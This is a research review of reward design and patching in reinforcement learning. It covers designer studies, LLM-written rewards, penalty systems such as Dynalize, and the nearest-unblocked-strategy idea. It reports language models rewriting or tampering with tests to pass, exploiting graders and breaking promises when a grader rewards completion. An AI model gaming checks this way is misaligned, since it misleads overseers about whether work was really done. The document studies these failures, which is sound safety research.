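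The notes would help to separate patches from experiments. Half of the participants named a perceived error at least once before changing the reward. One realised that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too harsh, because the agent would incur it on the way back to the water, whereas another gave one of the four situations "some arbitrary small value". A re-exploit rate calculated from this data would include uneventful successes, which collections of anecdotes lack.

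The rate would still come from a very simple world. With only four numbers to set, a designer can't add a penalty for one specific behaviour, as robot designers usually do. The agent also has few distinct ways to cheat, so the data would be a weak test of whether new exploits resemble old ones. And an agent doesn't always learn the best policy for its reward, so the reanalysis would also need trained agents.

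### Revising a reward with no agent in the loop

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, reused some of these rewards to test the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of recorded behaviours with their ranking by return under a reward function. If there are no ties, the coefficient is (P − Q)/(P + Q), where P is the number of pairs of behaviours in the same order in both rankings and Q is the number in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

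Their example is a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than the parked car's 0, but most people would rather the car stayed parked. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. With the coefficient, the success rate rose to between 93% and 95%, and participants reported a lighter workload. This comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because the ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's real measure of success, which gave participants a strong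 hint. The result without the coefficient is more relevant here, because if practitioners often can't tell by reading two four-number rewards which is better, they are unlikely to foresee what a new penalty will do in a reward with nineteen terms.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, moved from choosing rewards to tuning them. Another group of 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert (one of the researchers) had marked the better landing. Each time they changed the weights, they saw the return each clip would now receive. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers trained agents only on the final weights.

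| Group | Changes to the weights | Final coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns only | 8 | 0.68 | 0% |
| Returns only | 21 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Returns only | 54 | 0.41 | 0% |
| Returns only | 79 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Returns only | 86 | 0.64 | 99% |
| With coefficient | 5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| With coefficient | 16 | 0.42 | 0% |
| With coefficient | 19 | 0.75 | 60% |
| With coefficient | 55 | 0.73 | 17% |
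| With coefficient | 80 | 0.76 | 100% |
| With coefficient | 89 | 0.81 | 99% |

With the coefficient, average success was 63%, compared with 20% without it, and reported workload was 30% lower. The groups were very small, and one person accounted for all the success in the group without the coefficient.

Participants averaged 50 changes without the coefficient and 44 with it, although no agent was training, so none could have found a new exploit. A long series of weight changes in a repository is therefore weak evidence of many exploits, since the designer may just have been unsure what the weights should be.

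The table also shows why recorded clips cannot replace training. One participant's weights had a coefficient of 0.68 and never produced a landing on the pad, while another's had 0.62 and always did. The clips test a reward only on behaviours that someone has already recorded, and training can produce others. But the failures may not have been exploits. Two participants, who may have misread the sign convention, gave the distance term a positive weight, which rewards the lander for moving away from the pad. Neither reward produced a successful landing. On video, an agent that flies away because of a sign error could easily be mistaken for one that has found a loophole.

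### A language model as the designer

Automated systems keep much larger records. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, software that runs many such systems in a common form. The best known is Eureka, from 2024. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each reward.
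3. The system scores the policies on the task and keeps the reward behind the best one.
4. The language model sees the score and how each term of the reward changed during training, and writes revised versions.

In one recorded round, the language model wrote eight rewards for making a robot arm press a button. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Eureka kept the best and discarded the rest. An ordinary paper would probably have mentioned only the best one, but the log includes all eight.

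The BIRD team implemented 14 published methods and compared six of them on simulated robots, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Most searches ran for five rounds of eight rewards, training 40 policies per search. The team also switched 30 design choices on and off, such as how much history to give the language model. Only four clearly helped, and all were fairly simple. One was to judge each reward by the saved policy with the highest return under that reward, instead of the final policy.

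Later rounds brought diminishing returns. The team thinks this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and revisions mainly adjusted the weights without changing the structure. That explanation is plausible and fits the published excerpt from Eureka's log, but the paper doesn't report how many revisions changed only the weights.

Another experiment suggests that feedback often mattered less than the number of attempts. The team had Eureka write 16 rewards and varied the number of rounds, from a single round of 16 with no feedback to 16 rounds of one. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, the number of rounds made little difference. On three harder tasks, the single round did worst, so feedback helped. Much of the improvement in such a loop may come from writing many rewards and keeping the best, which involves no response to an earlier failure.

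An appendix measures how the rewards themselves changed. It compares each round's best reward with the reference reward, the hand-written one that comes with the simulator and is never shown to the language model. The comparison uses EPIC distance, which ignores differences of scale and the harmless kind of addition that Ng, Harada and Russell described. The distance is 0 for rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones.

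The language model's rewards started much closer to the reference than random rewards did, but revision brought them no closer on the robot-arm tasks. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. On four other tasks, one method's rewards moved closer to the reference and two methods' rewards moved farther away. The distance was also almost uncorrelated with the policies' scores, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.08 on the two sets of tasks.

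The measurement can't show that the revisions failed to fix the rewards, because the team computed the distance over movements by a competent policy. Exploits tend to involve movements that a competent policy never makes, such as sliding along on the knees. A revision could close or open such an exploit without changing the distance.

### Humanoids that score well without walking

The team also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two raters watched clips of simulated humanoids trained to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, with some flailing.

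Both raters were on the research team and knew what the study was for, but they didn't know which method had produced each clip. Their verdict on the humanoids is probably reliable, since 70 of their 73 ratings for naturalness were the lowest possible and they were highly confident in every one. But they found nearly all the humanoids unnatural, including those with low scores. The ratings alone therefore show that a high reference reward did not identify natural movement, but not that it caused unnatural movement.

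The stronger evidence came from two simple policies that the team wrote by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. Since neither policy was learned, the training algorithm cannot explain their scores, and the reference reward itself must give high scores to behaviour that is neither walking nor crawling.

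Nobody had patched the reference reward during the study, so these exploits were open from the start. The policies trained on rewards that the language model wrote, and most of the methods used the reference reward to choose among them. A method that selects this way will keep a reward that produces backward hopping if the hopping scores well. Designers who choose between patches by benchmark score run the same risk.

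A flawed score can also hide physical danger. In one task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. At one point, a policy that scored well pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force was not easy to see in the clips.

The study gives some evidence on whether exploits become harder to notice. When the policies were poor, a language model's ratings of the clips differed from the benchmark scores about as much as people's ratings did. When the policies scored well, the model's average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's stayed near 0.23. An automated check may therefore be least reliable on the policies a designer is most likely to keep. But these results compare good policies with poor ones, not late patches with early ones, and the benchmark scores are imperfect.

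### Revisions as evidence of what the designer wants

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) argues that when a designer revises a reward because it led to bad behaviour, the robot should treat every version as evidence about what the designer wants, and as good evidence only for the situations the designer has tested. Robots normally treat the latest version as the full definition of their task. The paper builds on *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, in which Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment and then inferred one common reward from the set.

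Let w* be the weights that express the designer's true intent, and w the weights the designer writes after testing in environments M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>n</sub>. He and Dragan assume that the probability of writing w is proportional to exp(β × S), where S is the total return, under w*, of the behaviour that w produces in those environments, and β is how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over w*, given w.

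Suppose a designer adds a knee penalty after watching a robot slide across flat ground. The new reward permits hopping if taken literally, but a system that treats it as evidence could infer that the designer probably dislikes sliding and remain uncertain whether the designer would accept hopping. The system could then look for a terrain where the new reward leads to hopping, and show the result to the designer before anyone relies on the robot.

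He and Dragan's method searches for such revealing environments. They tried it on a simplified driving task with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who each revised rewards over four rounds. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, in new environments than rewards the experts revised using random or especially crowded scenes. In some of the proposed scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision but broke none of the seven rules the researchers checked.

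Their account offers another explanation for patch-and-reexploit sequences. A new failure can appear because the designer has reached a new environment, even if the patch was harmless and the optimizer is no better than before. The random layouts in Hungry-Thirsty could easily produce such sequences.

Booth and colleagues consider their results support for treating rewards as evidence, and the layouts bear them out, since most rewards worked where the task was easy and many failed where it was hard. The designers' habit of ignoring totals is harder to fit into the model, because a number in a reward may reflect a mistake in reasoning rather than a preference. When designers patch one reward to cover every environment so far, He and Dragan treat each version as independent of the earlier ones. In practice a designer usually edits the previous version, so an old penalty may survive twenty edits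 only because nobody deleted it.

### What the logs leave open about optimizers

The evidence about designers is fairly good, but most of it comes from people who spent a short session on a toy problem. Someone who works on one robot for a year may learn to think about total reward, but may also leave more forgotten terms in the reward function.

There is much less evidence about how an optimizer responds to a patch. The Lunar Lander study trained no agents between revisions, and He and Dragan's model assumes the robot always finds the best behaviour for its reward. Hungry-Thirsty and BIRD include learning agents, but neither study counted exploits before and after each revision.

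A researcher could make such a count from BIRD's logs. On most tasks, the team paused training up to 20 times and recorded the policy's return under its own reward, its return under the reference reward, and its benchmark score. If the return under its own reward keeps rising while the benchmark score falls, the policy may be exploiting its reward. A researcher could look for this pattern before and after many revisions across roughly 1,500 searches, then watch the policies to rule out cases where the score fell because of a flaw in the benchmark.

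The results would need careful interpretation. Many BIRD revisions would not count as patches, because a revision usually responds to a score and training statistics, not to an exploit that someone has identified. One revision can also change several terms at once. Most of the methods train every policy from scratch, which removes any tendency to stay near the old behaviour. The team tested warm starts as one of its 30 design choices and found no clear benefit, but measured only the score. A warm start could leave the score unchanged and still affect which exploit the agent finds next.

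## What happens when patches are added during training and every step is logged?

Patches are easier to study in language models than in robots. While one model trains, another can read its output, describe an unwanted behavior in a sentence and add a penalty for it without stopping the run. Researchers know when each penalty started, so they can measure the behavior before and after. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues built such a system, Dynalize, for *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). Its logs come much closer than designers' recollections to an unselected record of patches and the exploits that followed them.

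### How Dynalize adds a penalty

Baldo and colleagues trained a language model to reply to a patient as a counsellor and to write a short story, two tasks in which no program can check the answer. The main reward came from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which they would prefer. Training lasted 200 steps, with 512 responses per step (16 for each of 32 prompts).

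Every five steps, the system looks for a new penalty:

1. A separate language model, the proposer, reads 32 responses from the previous step, along with their scores and the penalties already in force.
2. It looks for a flaw that the higher-scoring responses share and writes a description that a judge could apply to a single response. The flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards the proposal if an active penalty already covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty comes into force.
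4. A judge model checks every later response against all the active penalties.
5. If no response in a step triggers a penalty, the system retires it.

The reward is the reward-model score minus 0.5 for each penalty triggered. A reply that scores 1.2 but triggers two penalties gets 0.2, so it loses to a reply that scores 0.6 and triggers none. The wording of the penalties is never included in the input to the model being trained.

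Because the procedure is fixed in advance, uneventful steps stay in the record. But the proposer's instructions affect what it finds. They list length inflation, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical flaws, and all three appear in the results. They also require the proposer to skip any behaviour that already has a penalty, so most of the exploits in the log will look new whatever the policy does.

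### Twenty habits in counselling

Over about 40 opportunities, the proposer added 20 penalties to the counselling task. The first penalised telling patients what they had realised before they said so themselves. Others penalised asking several questions at once, opening with filler such as "Okay, so", and offering the patient a menu of options. The most common habits became much less frequent after the penalties but persisted at low rates. Several rarer habits that the proposer found late in training disappeared within a few steps, and the system retired their penalties.

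The story-writing task produced 15 penalties. The system introduced one for excessive length at step 25, retired it, and introduced it again at step 45. This is the only reintroduction listed for either task, and it is better called a relapse than a re-exploit because the same habit came back once the penalty was gone. The duplicate check covers only active penalties, so other habits may have returned and been penalized under new names. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom or technique matters.

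New penalties became much rarer in story writing but only slightly rarer in counselling. The proposer found 11 in the first 100 steps of each task, then four more in story writing and nine more in counselling over the next 100. Two hundred steps are too few to tell whether it would eventually have stopped finding new ones.

The penalties did improve the model's work. On MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, a run without penalties peaked at 3.69 and finished at 3.37, while the penalised run peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. On a story-writing test scored out of 100, the run without penalties fell from 58.9 to 54.8 and the penalised run from 62.1 to 60.5. The model that judged these tests was also the proposer, but two other judges gave similar results for counselling.

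### The run without penalties

The unpenalised run is even more useful as a control because it had no patches. Baldo and colleagues checked its final replies for all 20 counselling habits. Over 90% showed at least one, and the average reply showed more than four, compared with fewer than two in the penalised run. These habits can therefore arise without patches. Someone who had only Dynalize's log would see a new exploit after almost every patch and could easily blame the patches.

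A single reply can show several of these habits, for example by opening with "Okay", restating what the patient said and ending with two questions. Most of the habits were probably spreading side by side while the proposer worked through them one at a time. Even if all 20 had been present from the start, logging them would have taken about 100 steps. Many had probably gone unnoticed rather than been masked by a higher-reward exploit.

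Some of the habits also predate this training. The average number of habits in a reply almost tripled during the unpenalised run, so the model must have started with about one and a half per reply.

The clearest effect of a single patch was on replies that began with "Okay". Without penalties, their share grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening, and then the two runs diverged. Few published accounts of a patch include such a direct comparison.

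The 90% figure pools all the habits, so one or two could still have depended on the patches. Baldo and colleagues also chart how common each habit was in the run with penalties and the run without them. A habit that was more common with penalties might be an exploit that the patches created. But they compare only one run of each kind, so a small difference could be due to chance.

### Correcting the reward model itself

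Because a penalty leaves the reward model's own preferences unchanged, Baldo and colleagues tried to fix the reward model itself. They paired replies to the same prompt, one high-scoring with none of the penalised habits and the other with at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original reward model, retrained it, and used it to train the counselling model again.

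The result was much the same as before. Without penalties, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. With Dynalize, the proposer found 15 habits, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20.

The two lists overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. Both include a penalty called "Stacked multi-part questions", and both penalise restating the patient's words before a question, offering a menu of answers and explaining clinical reasoning at length. The corrective pairs targeted these habits, so at least part of the correction seems not to have worked.

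The second penalty in the new run was for a new habit, curt replies such as "Night." that end a conversation without any warmth. Most of the original penalties were for replies that said too much, so the corrective pairs probably favoured shorter ones, and the correction may have overshot. If so, the curt replies are an exploit created by the patch. Alternatively, the new run's first penalty, for long explanations, may have encouraged them, or they may have scored well all along. Re-scoring them with the original reward model would test this last explanation.

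### Penalising one exploit out of three

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran a simpler experiment with one patch and a known set of exploits. Their model solved arithmetic puzzles by completing a short program. It could also cheat in three main ways, by altering the puzzle or the test, and still earn full reward. Before reinforcement learning, it used each exploit in at most 2% of attempts.

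Without a patch, the model came to use one exploit in most attempts. When Ward and colleagues penalised that exploit, the model stopped using it entirely but used another in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. The second exploit had also earned full reward before the patch, so this is good evidence that the first exploit had masked it. The detector that prompted the patch would not have detected the second exploit.

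*Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses the same puzzles with a different model, penalised the model whenever hacking was detected. Hacking stayed below 20%, and the model could still solve puzzles honestly. This method needs some access to the true result during training, which designers often lack. The comparison is loose, but the result fits the idea that a broad patch leaves fewer exploits.

A broad patch also worked in *Gaia2* (2026). An agent had learned to put increasingly complicated code into its answers, which led the grading model to accept wrong ones. The researchers added a general style check and report that it prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

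### SocioHack and its growing rulebook

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments, in which each successful loophole becomes a new written rule, in SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two imitate real regulations, such as those on airline tickets and drug patents, whose loopholes the authorities later closed. They removed the historical fixes and tested whether the loopholes would be rediscovered in training. Another 20 systems have planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those to invented worlds.

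At each step, the model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and the patches so far, and writes six plans. A second model works out what each plan would achieve and scores it. A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward, while a compliant plan gets 0.5, or 1 if its score beats the best so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the compliant plans.

The reward therefore encourages the model to get around the patches. Once a patch closes a loophole, the model has to find a compliant plan that still scores well, and it gets a bonus for setting a record. The results are good evidence of what a model can find under this pressure, but weaker evidence about an ordinary patch, which removes the reward for one exploit without adding a bonus for beating earlier results.

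Within ten steps, training recovered loopholes corresponding to 61.25% of the historical fixes. Repeatedly prompting the same model with a growing patch list, without training it, recovered 42.81%. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that training matters more than the patch list alone.

In another comparison, they asked the untrained model for 60 plans in a single pass, the same number as in the training runs, without feedback from new patches. These plans covered 53.75% of the historical fixes. The model could therefore find more than half of the known loopholes before any patching began. On the invented worlds, this method did better than training, 60.60% to 52.10%.

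There was no comparison run that trained the model in the same way but added no patches, so we can't tell how much of training's advantage came from the patches and how much from ordinary practice at scoring well.

Liu and colleagues also multiplied the scoring criteria's penalties for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many historical loopholes the model eventually found.

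They then extended five of the historical simulations from 10 steps to 100.

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Step with the best score | Pass rate at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

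Loopholes kept accumulating, but the best scores came by step 12 in three of the five runs. The list of exploits can therefore keep growing even when patches are working, in the sense that each new exploit scores lower than the best earlier ones.

The zeros in the last column for four of the runs could easily be due to chance, since each step has only six plans and a single plan accounts for 17%. They are not enough to show that the model had run out of compliant plans.

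Counting loopholes is also difficult because one plan can use several. Liu and colleagues print a plan for buying cheap airline tickets that matches nine of the ten historical fixes. If the system had patched those nine practices separately, the log would have looked as if the model found a new loophole after each patch, even though it had described all nine in one plan.

### A rebound without a patch

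A sequence of events can look like a patch followed by a re-exploit even if nobody patched anything. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems and gave them permission to rewrite the tests that graded their answers, but did not tell them to do so. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test.

For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the new tests too. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases in five training runs for each model.

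Suppose a designer had added a weak penalty for tampering at step 10 of training. The tampering would have faded, apparently because of the penalty, and then returned in a new form at about step 25. This would have looked like a typical re-exploit, but the same thing would have happened without the penalty. Only a comparison run without the penalty could have shown that it wasn't the cause.

Wu and Tang attribute the return to tampering to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. When they used easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly, but the other still went back to tampering. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to tampering, which is fairly direct evidence for their explanation.

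A patch may hold for longer if the intended behaviour already earns a reasonable reward, because the policy has less to gain from another exploit. Wu and Tang did not test this, but they did try penalizing responses that another language model judged to be cheating. The penalty reduced test tampering from 99.9% to 31.6% in one model and from 78.9% to 23.6% in the other. The remaining cheating was still test tampering, so the patch was incomplete, but the models had not switched to a new exploit.

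### The nearest thing from robotics

No published robot study appears to log a series of exploits, the penalty added for each one, and what the robot did next. The closest is *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), which records more than 70 training runs for a simulated four-legged robot, grouped into 14 waves. An AI agent made most of the changes to the reward, while a person set the general direction.

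The agent was mainly trying to make the robot follow speed commands over rough ground, not to catch exploits. In the seventh wave, it heavily penalized tilting, standing at the wrong height and contact forces. The robot's body hit the ground in every episode, and the robot made no progress. After the agent reduced the penalties, the robot learned to walk.

In the later waves, however, the best runs used the same heavy weights for tilting and height as the failed run, but with a stronger reward for following commands and a much smaller penalty for contact forces. The weight of a penalty is therefore hard to judge without the rest of the reward, and a log that listed only the penalties would have been misleading.

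The record also includes a robot that survived most episodes by standing still. It received a reward of only 3.1, while a robot trained with another method walked and received 65.6. Khandelwal and Gupta write that the two runs shared a reward, although they describe the reward weights differently in their list of runs. If the rewards were the same, the first robot had failed to learn rather than found an exploit, since walking earned far more.

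Simulator crashes make it even harder to trace the effects of single changes. The eleventh wave was the first in which every run finished. The archive is a good record of practical robot training, but it can't provide a re-exploit rate.

Researchers have automated repeated patching for other control tasks. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (2023), a person watches the agent at intervals during training, marks unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong with it. A second program learns to recognise that behaviour and adjusts the reward for the next round.

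In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare the behaviour of the trained policy with that of a reference policy. They use preferences between the two to fit a correction, which they add to the original reward before the next round of training. The method favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising it for the preferred one, so the correction works much like a learned penalty. In their experiments, a computer model supplies the preferences, so researchers could run many rounds without collecting human labels. If they saved the policy and the reward after each round, they would have most of what they needed to study re-exploits outside language models.

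### What carries over to robots

The arithmetic of penalties is the same for language models and robots, but the two explore very differently, so how often language models re-exploit a patched reward is a poor guide to how often robots will.

Ward and colleagues' model already used each exploit occasionally before reinforcement learning began, so training only had to make the exploits more common. A walking robot often starts with random movements and has to discover every gait, including any that exploit the reward, so it may never find an exploit that would score highly.

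Penalties can also interfere with that discovery. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) examines rewards that Anthropic's Claude wrote for simulated walking robots. One humanoid reward multiplies the points for moving forward by a measure of how upright the robot is and a measure of how well it faces forward. A stumbling robot that scored 0.4 on each measure would get only 16% of the points for its speed, and it would lose 8 points if the episode ended early. The paper suggests that this may leave too weak a signal for the robot to discover walking. A reward like this could also keep a robot from discovering its next exploit, and the designer might wrongly conclude that the patch had removed the incentive.

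A version of Dynalize for robots would also be harder to build. Dynalize's proposer can read the whole of a counselling reply, but a video of a robot can hide its speed or, as with the itch-scratching arm, its force. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for robot arms, but only 0.26 for humanoids. The reviewers also found camera angles that hid the outcome from a model judging the clips. A robot proposer would need the simulator's measurements of force and speed as well as the video.

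Dynalize also keeps training the same policy after each penalty, so its results apply most directly to robots with a warm start.

The biggest difference may be that one counselling reply can contain four habits, whereas a robot can't slide on its knees and hop at the same moment. Dynalize's unpenalised run could therefore reveal many habits at once. But if a robot trained without patches didn't hop, that would prove very little, so researchers would also have to re-score the hopping.

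## Do optimizers move to the nearest strategy left open?

If a robot switches from knee-sliding to another exploit, such as hopping, after sliding is penalized, this supports the nearest-unblocked-strategy hypothesis only if the new exploit is closer to sliding than the others the robot could have used. "Close" has at least four reasonable meanings, and the same two exploits can be close under one meaning and far apart under another.

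### Four meanings of "nearest"

To check whether two exploits involve similar actions, a researcher can put both policies in the same situations and average the difference between the commands they send to each joint. The choice of situations affects the result because one policy may rarely encounter some of them, as when a robot that has learned to hop is tested on its knees.

They may also take the robot through similar states. Let μ<sub>A</sub>(s) be the share of its time that behaviour A spends in state s. A standard measure of the distance between behaviours A and B is

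D(A, B) = ½ Σ<sub>s</sub> |μ<sub>A</sub>(s) − μ<sub>B</sub>(s)|,

which is 0 if they divide their time identically and 1 if they have no states in common. With only three states and invented numbers, the robot's options might look like this.

| Behaviour | Knees on the ground | Only feet on the ground | In the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee-sliding | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Hopping | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Walking | 0% | 95% | 5% |

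The distance from sliding to hopping is ½(0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.9, and so is the distance from sliding to walking. Any behaviour that avoids the penalty is at least 0.9 away from sliding, because it must keep the knees off the ground. A fair test should therefore leave out the penalised feature, or compare the new exploit only with others that also avoid the penalty. If the states recorded the robot's speed instead of knee contact, sliding and hopping might be almost identical.

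Two exploits may depend on the same flaw, meaning that one correction to the reward would keep both from scoring well. Sliding and hopping, for example, both benefit from a reward for forward speed that ignores how the legs move, so requiring the feet to alternate would stop both. Researchers need to decide how broadly to describe a flaw before they see the next exploit, because under a description as broad as "the reward favors things other than walking", all exploits share a flaw.

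Finally, the new exploit may be near in the sense that the learner needs little further training to reach it from the old policy. A robot halfway between sliding and hopping may fall over, so getting from one to the other could take a lot of training even though both exploit the same flaw. The size of a change to a network's weights is also a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that specialists in diverse tasks lie densely around a pretrained model's weights.

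The measures can disagree about real cases too. In Douglas Lenat's account of the naval wargame, the program Eurisko had moderately damaged warships swap places with fuel tenders in the rear. The organisers changed the rules so that swaps took longer. One of the loopholes that followed was to have a damaged ship sink itself to avoid making the fleet less agile. Both tricks stop damaged ships from weakening the fleet, but retreating and sinking are very different actions. Lenat blames the rule change for the new loophole, but if the old rules already let ships sink themselves, swapping may only have masked it.

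### If the search is local

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, as Yudkowsky does, that behaviours similar to a high-scoring one tend to score well too. Local search is a separate reason to expect the new strategy to resemble the old one, because a learner can only build on what it already does.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how common a trait becomes during training. Let s be the amount of the trait in an attempt, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes that attempt's probability. If s stays fixed for each attempt, the update changes the trait's average level by Cov(ω, s), the covariance of the two. For example, if a robot hops in 1% of its attempts and an update makes each of those attempts 1.5 times as likely, hopping rises to 1.5%. If the robot never hops, the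 update has no hopping attempts to make more likely. Random noise in its movements may give it a tiny chance of hopping, but that chance can be too small to matter in practice.

A strategy that is already common can therefore stay ahead of one with a higher return for some time. Suppose a knee-sliding robot already slides on its shins in 5% of attempts and hops in 0.1%. A knee penalty leaves shin-sliding with a return of 9 and hopping with 10. Suppose also that each update raises the odds of hopping relative to shin-sliding by 5%. Hopping then needs about 80 updates to become as common as shin-sliding. A designer who stops after 50 will see about four shin-slides for every hop and may conclude that the optimizer moved to the nearest strategy. A designer who stops after 150 will see about 30 hops for every shin-slide. A new policy that tried both equally often would favour hopping from the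 start.

The next exploit should therefore depend on which behaviours the patch covers and on whether the designer used a warm start. Experiments with language models give some evidence that starting points matter. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning quickly selects among reasoning patterns a model already has, and that much of the improvement in those patterns comes later. In one experiment, the selection took about 40 steps. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" learning, in which strategies that lead early tend to increase their lead.

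A warm start might also prevent a re-exploit. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies strategy collapse, in which one strategy crowds out the others. If a robot now rarely tries anything but sliding, a penalty for sliding may leave it with no good alternative to build on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks because the field lacks a principled account of how training history affects an agent's behaviour in new environments.

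Training history can also make unrelated exploits look alike. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Similarly, a robot could keep the crouch it had used for sliding while it exploited an unrelated flaw, and the two exploits would look closely related on video.

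### If the flaws are unrelated

If a reward contains many separate flaws, exploits should appear in order of how much reward they yield and how easy they are to discover, regardless of what the designer patched. Hopping should follow knee-sliding if it yields the most reward and is the easiest to discover of the exploits left, whether the designer stopped knee-sliding with a penalty or by making the knees rough.

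In this comparison, ease of discovery has to mean how easily a fresh policy finds a strategy. If it meant how easily the current policy finds one, it would be the same as a short path for the learner, and the two explanations would make the same prediction.

Return alone is a poor guide to the order in which optimizers adopt strategies. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents earned reward for satisfying simulated needs. The agents learned to keep repeating an easy action that reset those needs and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have earned the most reward. Optimizers can evidently settle on an easy exploit even when another behaviour would earn more.

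Consecutive policies can also resemble each other when nobody patches anything. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent in a grid world learns to find cheese, which is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moves up and left with equal probability. It then heads reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally learns to go straight to the cheese. Each policy is a refinement of the one before. Researchers studying re-exploits therefore need to know how similar successive policies would have been without a patch.

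A defect in the learner could also produce similar failures. An Arbital article describes a hypothetical early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board "for strange reasons". If the programmer forbids that, the program may throw its queen onto the left edge. Its definition of winning is correct, so neither mistake comes from a flaw in the goal.

### If the policy has learned to seek reward

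A learner might also acquire a general tendency to work out what earns reward and do it. A patch would then remove one exploit but leave the tendency intact, and the next exploit might resemble the old one only in being a way to earn reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high reward out of habit, without representing the grader, is not reward-seeking by this definition.

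To measure this, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The opposing preferences matter because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume that its users want the same thing. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

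They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The earlier version's figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents made it break the promise much less often than usual. But whether the late version broke the promise clearly depended on what it had read about the grader.

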